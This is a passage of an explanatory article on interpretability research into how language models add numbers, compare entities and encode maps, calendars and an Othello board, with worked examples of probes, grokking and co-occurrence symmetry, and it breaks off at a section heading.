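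A program sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule like these. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule should apply, and fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the affected problems because several types of rule contribute to each answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

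The researchers examined saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training and found that the rules accumulated gradually. The rules were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they still were at the end of training. The researchers found no sign that a general method ever replaced them.

This is strong evidence that these neurons matter and that each responds to a simple pattern. It is weaker evidence that they aren't parts of one larger method, because the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at plots of single neurons. Part of such a method might also look like a simple rule when plotted on its own.

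### One method for every sum

Gradient descent can find a general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Their main network had one layer and a limit of 113, so 100 plus 20 equalled 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

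The network learned to represent numbers as angles and to add them by adding rotations. A full turn returns to the start, so sums that reach the limit start again from 0. With a limit of 7, for example, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The numbers 5 and 4 are at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, which add up to about 462.9 degrees. That is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2, which is correct because 5 plus 4 is 9, or 2 more than 7.

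A network can't rotate anything, so it does this with sines and cosines. Its first weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For 5 these are (−0.22, −0.97), and for 4 they are (−0.90, −0.43). The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two points using the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

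sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The result is (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2. The output weights score each possible answer, with angle C, by computing cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. This step is only a weighted sum, because C is fixed for each answer.

One circle leaves some wrong answers with high scores. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which each unit turns twice as far, separates them better:

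| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from steps of 51.4° | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score from steps of 102.9° | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With a limit of 113, the best wrong answer on any one circle scores 0.998, so a single circle barely separates it from the right answer. The network used five circles. Removing any one of them from its output greatly raised the loss, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The same steps work for every pair, including pairs the network never saw in training.

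### Why the general method appeared late

The network didn't use this method at first. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had described this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they looked for it in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy did using only the five circles, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied increasingly on the circles, even for pairs it had memorised, though its test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after this long, gradual change, as the memorised answers faded.

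The loss on the training pairs was already close to zero, so the network probably kept changing because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once both methods give the right answers, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights overall, which here was the circles. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), the networks never grokked. With enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, without the delay.

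It isn't clear how common grokking is outside tasks like this. Barez and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found it beyond algorithmic tasks, but *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks.

### The shape of numbers in models trained on text

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

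All three models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal numbers, since the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. The number 37 is seven tenths of the way round that circle, at the same point as 7 and 87. On the circle with period 2, all odd numbers share one point. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalised helix.

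To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the helix's reconstruction of the right one. The helix describes a number with only nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. Patching it in raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's full activity and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary that also used nine values. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

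In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn this into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the same method as the modular addition networks. But they couldn't find the step that multiplies sines and cosines to make the sum's helix. That step is the core of the method, so their evidence leaves open how the model gets from the two numbers to the sum.

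A helix by itself isn't evidence of an arithmetic method either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models generally have periodic number features, but that whether a linear probe can use them to separate numbers depends on the training data, the architecture, how text is split into tokens and the variant of gradient descent.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The heuristics and the helix are partly compatible. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 will respond to particular last digits, and one that takes input from the circle with period 2 will respond to even or odd numbers. A neuron that takes input from the line can respond to a range of numbers. Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are therefore what one would expect from examining the helix one neuron at a time. The remaining disagreement is whether these neurons work together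 as a reusable method or merely add up their separate contributions.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) offers good evidence for a reusable method. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for plain addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

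Patching supports this account. When the researchers copied activity from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. They also copied activity from month questions that the model gets wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of those cases, the patched model gave the correct sum, which is 30 in the October example. This suggests that the model had often added correctly but then failed to find the month.

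So the model doesn't have a separate set of rules for each kind of question, contrary to what the strongest version of the third view would suggest. But although it handles most questions about months and weekdays, Feucht and colleagues found that it couldn't do arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24 when they asked for it explicitly. They also had to make the circles ten times as strong as normal to steer its answers, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute.

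A fully general method would also work for longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits than those in training, even after the model's representation of numbers had improved. The paper calls the result of such training "local arithmetic geometry". But some mistakes in long sums look like those of a real but noisy method. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues found wrong answers tended to be off by one because noise disturbed the model's internal signal for carrying.

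Most of these experiments tested models that are now fairly old and small, and that gave their answers in a single prediction. A model that writes out its steps can add column by column, as people do.

### From the famous country to the larger one

In arithmetic a model accumulates rules, but in other tasks it moves from one rule to another during training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but France appears about three times as often in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. A model that picks the more frequent name will answer France, and so will one that always picks the first name in the question.

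The researchers trained networks with 163 million weights on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, plus sentences stating correct comparisons. Throughout training, they used a statistical model to predict each network's choices from three clues: how often each name had appeared so far, which name came first in the question, and the true areas. If the predictions got much worse without a clue, the network's choices must have followed that clue closely.

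When comparisons made up 0.1% of the text, the network went through three phases. It first chose the more common name, a reasonable guess because larger countries tend to be mentioned more. This habit peaked at step 200 and was mostly gone by step 1,000. The network then chose by position, and from about step 2,500 its choices increasingly followed the true areas. With 0.01% or no comparisons, it never progressed beyond choosing by position. With 1%, it went straight from choosing the more common name to answering correctly.

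When Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the network's preference for common country names weakened and it learned the task sooner. This is causal evidence because they changed the data themselves, but they acknowledge that selecting for rare countries also changes the topics of the text.

In another run, the researchers left 20% of the pairs out of the comparison sentences. The network's choices on those pairs followed the true areas about as closely as its choices on the others, so it hadn't simply memorised pairs. It may still have learned a ranking of countries rather than their areas. The method can't distinguish the two because it examines only the network's choices.

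The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text with no added comparisons. The versions with 1 and 7 billion weights never progressed beyond the position rule on the country question. The 13-billion version began to use the true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version did so after about 400 billion tokens. By the end of this stage of training, the largest model chose the right country in both word orders for 78% of pairs.

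Chan and colleagues also tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, each with one variant asking for the larger item and one asking for the smaller. Some variants skipped a phase, but the phases mostly came in the same order. In the earliest saved copy of the model, name frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of the 18 variants. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the early preference for common names can't be partial knowledge of the answers.

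The old rules don't disappear completely. Late in training, the small networks were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. At least in these networks, the better method seems to have outweighed the old rule.

### The same output from a tidier network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training generally leaves networks disorganised. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, for instance by doing arithmetic one way in calculus and another in physics. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing someone's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them.

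Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so researchers can also display each neuron's activity as an image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but only the bred network was orderly inside. Changing the weights of the bred networks also varied meaningful parts of their images far more cleanly than changing the weights of the trained ones.

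The demonstration is weak evidence about language models, and Kumar and colleagues call the comparison "a rough analogy". The trained network only had to reproduce one image, so it gained nothing by learning a regularity once instead of several times. A language model, by contrast, has to predict varied text that it has never seen. Comparing the bred and trained networks also doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the bred networks grew from simpler ones over many generations, guided by human choices.

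Kumar and colleagues mention adding numbers as an example of a concept that training might fracture. Llama-3.1-8B, however, uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for four kinds of question, which is close to the reuse that the researchers thought might be missing. This finding covers one skill in one model, so their hypothesis may still be right about others.

### When training favours a general rule

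More varied data favours a general rule over memorising, because only memorising takes more of a network's resources as the number of examples grows. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used this difference to explain grokking. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough set of examples, and Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this.

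A network's capacity can affect whether it memorises the examples or learns the rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between the two. They trained small transformers on modular division, and separately measured how long networks of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Some of the smaller networks had enough capacity to memorise the examples but learned the rule first, because memorising would have taken longer. Larger networks memorised first and learned the rule later.

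Networks took longer to memorise data that would fill more of their capacity. By their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 passes when the data fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. They predicted that with limits above about 168, no size of network would consistently memorise first. When they tried limits of 197 and 199, no size memorised first in all ten runs.

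Extra capacity can delay a general solution when it makes memorising easy, but it helps when that solution is too big for a small model. Modular division is a single compact rule that even a small network can hold. Comparing countries takes facts about each country, which a language model has to store alongside everything else it learns, and in the OLMo-2 results only the larger models learned to do it.

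Regularisation and time matter most after the training loss has become low. In modular addition, training with weight decay ran for thousands of passes, long enough to replace memorised answers that were useless on new pairs. Arithmetic heuristics are harder to displace because they work on many new problems. Replacing them would improve only the few predictions they get wrong, which account for a tiny part of the loss on ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether regularisation could stop models from settling on early heuristics.

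A general rule is therefore most likely where a skill appears often and in many forms, and where partial rules would keep causing mistakes that add substantially to the training loss. Addition of everyday numbers meets these conditions fairly well, so Llama's shared neurons are roughly what one would expect. Sums with many more digits are rare in text, so a method that fails on them adds very little to the loss.

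## What it shows that a model's activity encodes maps and calendars

Places and dates are another good test of the three views because researchers can check what they read from a model's activity against an atlas or a list of dates. The word-statistics view predicts that a probe will locate cities no better from that activity than from static word embeddings, whereas a model of the world might include something like a map.

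### A map in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map and timeline from a language model's activity. They collected six lists of entries with known locations or dates. Three lists covered places in the world, the United States and New York City. The others covered historical figures, creative works such as songs and films, and newspaper headlines. The world list has 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and the list of historical figures has 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000.

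They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models, and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the year, and tested them on names left out of the fitting. For the 70-billion-weight version, R-squared was 0.91 for places in the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the year a historical figure died. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, where most of the names are obscure.

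The probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations that reflect the real world. They concluded that their results favoured coherent representations, and that the models have the basic ingredients of a world model. They only conjectured that the models use these ingredients in a fuller model of cause and effect.

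They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has one feature for each country and no information about where countries are. A probe could multiply the France feature by France's latitude, do the same for every other country, and add up the results. It would place every French town in the middle of France and still score well, even though the locations came from the probe rather than the model.

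To test whether the model itself represents space, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict where places in that country are. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

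### What a probe can learn by itself

The objection about countries applies more generally, because any probe may supply the knowledge it seems to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much this happens. They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, using probes that labelled each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types.

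Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. "Cat" might always have label 17. Nothing about English makes "cat" a 17, so a probe can only get this right by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
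|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real labels. But the neural-network probe could memorise almost anything, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real labels than its second, but the second was more selective.

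Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random labels and looked like the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also makes their labels easier to memorise.

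A control also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, assigns random labels according to position in a model's written reasoning, because its probes might have used position as a clue. Memorised names can't explain Gurnee and Tegmark's result, because they tested their probes on new names. If every place had random coordinates, the probes would do no better than chance on places they hadn't seen.

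Texts about neighbouring places mention the same languages, weather and institutions, and these word associations are the clue that matters for maps. A test with random labels can't detect reliance on them, because the associations are real and extend to new places.

### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, designed a control for this clue. He repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analyses of world places and historical figures, but replaced the model's activity with static word embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which represent each word with 300 numbers. No network processes the names. For a name with several words, he averaged their vectors, which discards the word order.

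The static embeddings predicted coordinates with an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had reached 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. So more than half of the apparent map is available without a language model, but Llama-2's activity is clearly better, and the prediction that it would do no better than static embeddings is wrong.

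A defender of the word-statistics view can reply that static embeddings capture word statistics poorly. They give "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Llama-2 takes context into account and learned from far more text. Barenholtz therefore examined what Llama-2's extra accuracy consists of.

Most of the accuracy came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A predictor that does only this can have a very high R-squared. For example, Oslo and Tromsø in Norway are at latitudes of about 60 and 70 degrees, and Nairobi and Mombasa in Kenya are at about −1 and −4. A predictor that uses only the country, and gives each city the average of its pair, would put both Norwegian cities at 65 and both Kenyan ones at −2.5. Its R-squared would be 0.99, although it can't show which Norwegian city is further north.

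In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, guessing the average position of the correct country scores 0.96, and knowing only the century of death scores almost exactly 1. Within countries, predictions from the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and both correlations were close to zero for GloVe. Neither model could put people who died in the same century in order of death.

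One would expect word associations to reveal countries and centuries. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors were more similar to place names the further east or west the places were. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to the names of American universities such as "purdue". None of these words is a coordinate, but a probe can combine many of them to estimate one.

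### Knowing which place a name refers to

Averaged word vectors have another handicap, because they can't tell apart places or people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These results are for the places and people that have such a vector:

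| | Coordinates: R-squared (latitude / longitude) | Coordinates: typical error | Year of death: R-squared | Year of death: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

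By R-squared, the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death. But their typical error on places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. Because R-squared squares the errors, a method that avoids huge mistakes can score as well as one that is usually much closer. The comparison also favors the article vectors, because they start with the right place or person, while a language model has to identify it from the name, and because they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place list. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can contain most of this information, not as a fair competitor.

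One of his own tests suggests that Llama-2 encodes more than which country a place is in. He removed from its activity everything he could predict linearly from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had apparently captured little local detail because the country matters much more to its score. After he also removed what static embeddings could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 encodes roughly where places are within a country, and a linear method can't find much of that information in the static embeddings.

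In the hardest test, the probe had to locate places on a continent missing from its training data, and every representation did worse than guessing the average position every time. When a historical period was missing instead, Pythia and Llama-2 did slightly better than guessing the average, and the static embeddings did worse.

Barenholtz found a similar overlap for emotions. Other researchers had reported that a model's activity reveals what a character feels even in stories that never name the emotion. Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of such stories, compared with about 8% by guessing. A story that avoids the word "grief" can still use other words associated with grief.

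### Whether models use the map and the calendar

Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even for new names, can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack a model of the world. The largest language model he tested has 7 billion weights, and he leaves open whether Llama-2's advantage reflects richer associations or something of a different kind. Most importantly, he leaves open what the causal evidence shows, because static embeddings can show what information is available but not what a model does with it.

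Gurnee and Tegmark provided some causal evidence. They found single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. In Llama-2-7B, they held one of these "time neurons" at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed each time. When they switched off a "space neuron", the model became worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes.

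In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues intervened on two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), they pushed the models' activity for a city away from the value that a probe associated with its true coordinates, and the models then got much worse at naming the city's country. The 2025 paper adds that these models had only learned to predict text, so their answers should not be judged by whether they are true.

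These interventions are evidence that the directions affect the output. But word associations could also provide coarse categories such as a country, a continent or a decade. The interventions don't show the consistent changes in distances and time zones that moving a city on a map should produce.

The evidence on calendars is more detailed, and it shows that a model can encode a structure without being able to use it for a related task. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that several language models, including GPT-2, arrange the weekdays and the months in circles. A circle seems ideal for answering questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, as it is for modular addition, but GPT-2 could not answer them when tested.

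Llama-3.1-8B can, but it uses the ordinary addition that Feucht and colleagues found. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible pattern for months, weekdays and clock times. Interventions aimed at the input had more effect in earlier layers, and those aimed at the answer in later ones. A model may therefore use the circle to read the question and state the answer, but do the sum elsewhere.

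### Why the months form a circle

If GPT-2 can't calculate with its circle of months, it is worth asking why training produced one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often words occur together. For each pair of words, they compare the actual frequency of the pair with the frequency expected if the words were unrelated:

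excess = (actual − expected) / average of the two

The excess for a pair of months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. It is about the same for January and February as for November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount leaves the excess nearly unchanged.

Word-embedding methods choose vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors entry by entry, and adding up the products, comes as close as possible to their excess. The shape that the vectors form can therefore be calculated from the table of excesses. The four seasons are enough to show how, with invented values of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

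| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every row has a mean of 0.55. Subtracting it removes what all the seasons share, and spring's row becomes 0.45, −0.05, −0.35, −0.05.

The next step is to find the table's eigenvectors, the patterns that it only stretches or shrinks. One is (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts spring with autumn. Multiplying it by spring's row gives 0.45 + 0.35, or 0.8. Summer's row gives −0.05 + 0.05, or 0. Autumn's gives −0.8 and winter's gives 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8, and this factor is called its eigenvalue. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts summer with winter, also has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The only other pattern left is (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2.

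To get the coordinates of the seasons, each pattern is scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0° | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 90° | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | 180° | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 270° | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates, which are 0.63 times the cosine and sine of the season's angle, put the seasons on the corners of a square in the right order. The third is smaller and bends the square into a saddle by raising two opposite corners and lowering the other two. With twelve months instead of four seasons, the same calculation gives twelve points around a circle. The circle appears because winter is as close to spring as spring is to summer, even though the fact that the year is a cycle isn't given as an input.

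Years of history have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve instead of a circle. Their coordinates are still waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest. This helps explain why a linear probe can read off a date. The year's value rises in a straight line, which a weighted sum of waves can approximate, and the few strongest waves account for most of the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced points. If a probe uses the r strongest coordinates, its squared error can fall roughly as 1/r on a line and 1/√r on a surface such as a map.

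The waves may also explain some of the probes' failures on continents left out of their training data. A linear probe fitted to one part of a curve may not fit the rest, so it could fail even if the model's map were accurate.

Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found the predicted circle of months and curve of years. The activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, had similar shapes. The departures from the theory also came from the text. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses at length. "May" was out of place in the static embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, where the prompt showed that "May" meant the month, the circle improved from layer to layer.

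### Removing the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes simply from sentences that mention neighbouring months together. They removed the evidence from all sentences in which two months occur together by resetting the figure for every pair of months to what chance would give. Embeddings computed from the altered table still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, and they came close to reproducing the removed figures.

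This works because many other words follow the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. The table covers 25,000 words, so it has 625 million entries, of which only 144 concern pairs of months. In a separate test, the twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but it could not be recovered when the numbers from one to seventeen replaced the seasonal words.

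The order of the months is therefore stored in more than the associations between their names. The embeddings recover it from the effect of the time of year on how often many different words appear. The time of year is a hidden variable of the kind that, on the second view, a good predictor must find, yet a method that only counts pairs of words can find it.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the argument to other symmetries, meaning systematic ways of exchanging words that leave the excesses unchanged. One example uses chords instead of words, and counts which chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting every chord by the same interval left the figures roughly unchanged, and so did turning every chord upside down, which swaps major and minor.

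They worked out the possible arrangements of the 24 major and minor chords from this symmetry alone. The strongest arrangement in the Bach data is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to show which keys are closely related. The embeddings matched the prediction almost perfectly.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether seven open models with 32 to 235 billion weights encode the positions of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They used prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" and fitted a linear map from each model's activity to positions on a sphere, leaving the object being tested out of the fit. The map worked for six of the models, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees at best.

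It's unclear how the models use this sphere, if they use it at all. It almost disappeared from the strongest components of the activity when the prompts were about something other than position, such as a star's age. The models can also locate objects much more accurately than the sphere suggests. The sphere was much harder to decode from gpt-oss-120b than from the other models, yet gpt-oss-120b located over 70% of the objects to within 1 degree when asked directly for their coordinates.

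Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. In reply, Storan and colleagues showed that if the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the embeddings should contain spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The slowest waves form a plain sphere, and the faster ones add finer patterns. The team found the waves in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

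They also looked for the sphere's structure in text, using four old star guides with 131,000 tokens in total. Embeddings computed from these books had an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled objects gave 0.22. The activity of Mistral Large 2, one of the seven models, reached 0.92. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would close the gap, which is still very little compared with a large model's training data.

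However, Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics tracked the true angles. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such relation. The result therefore shows that the word statistics of some writing reflect the layout of the sky, but not that models learned the layout from those statistics. The proofs also apply only to word embeddings, and most families of words have no obvious symmetry. For language models, support for the theory comes from how well its predictions match observations.

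### Structure that arrives through statistics

The symmetry account undermines the choice Gurnee and Tegmark posed between superficial statistics and representations of the real world. The tilt of the Earth makes some months cold. People ski in those months and write about it, so "ski" occurs near "December", and the embeddings take their shape from such pairings. Each of these steps preserves the structure of the year, so the circle is still a structure of the year even though word statistics are enough to produce it. But because those statistics are enough, finding the circle in a language model doesn't show that the model has gone beyond them.

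One can still defend the word-statistics view by arguing that the model's map records how people write about places. Where writing and the world differ, the map would follow the writing, as the curve of years does around the world wars. The map may also be a by-product that the model seldom uses, like GPT-2's representation of months. This view fits the decoding results well, but it requires abandoning the idea that word statistics are superficial, since they contain enough information for a usable calendar and a rough atlas.

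The case for a world model begins with Li and colleagues' definition, under which a match between the model's activity and the world counts regardless of what produced it, as long as the same simple mapping fails on the raw input and certain other conditions are met. Barenholtz averaged the vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to a place name's tokens before any layer has processed them, and could predict latitude and longitude from the average with an R-squared of 0.53 and 0.60. Much of the geographic information is therefore already in the token vectors, which the model learned in training. The layers add the rest, including most of the precision and some detail within countries. What they add is the best evidence here for something more than fixed associations, but it doesn't show that the model reasons with a map.

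Barenholtz suggests testing for word association with text in which a property conflicts with the words that usually go with it. A story might describe a town with a French name, French food and a French mayor, and mention once that it lies on the coast of Vietnam. Averaged static embeddings would put the town near France. If a probe on a language model's activity put it in Vietnam, the model must have used the location stated in the sentence. If changing that activity also changed the model's answers about the town's climate and neighbours, word association would be a much less plausible explanation.

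## Othello: whether a model uses the board it infers, and why training builds it

A board game allows a cleaner version of the Vietnamese town test, because the rules determine exactly how a model's answers should change when its encoding of the board changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They then tested whether it had inferred the board and whether its predictions depended on what it had inferred.

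### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In the paper's notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, white starts with discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. If black plays C5, it traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. The middle of the board then looks like this, with white's three legal replies marked:

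| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | | legal | black | legal |
| D | | black | black | |
| E | | white | black | legal |

A game record lists only the squares played, such as "C5, C6". There are 60 possible tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The record leaves out the colours of the discs, and a disc can change colour many times in one game. To know which moves are legal, a reader has to work out the effects of all the moves so far.

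The network had 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its weights started out random, so it had no initial information that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on only about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

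There are far too many possible Othello games to memorise. As a further check, Li and colleagues trained a network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of the possibilities. When tested on those excluded games, it chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. The network had never seen these move sequences, though some of the boards may have been familiar, since different moves can lead to the same board.

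### Reading the board and editing it

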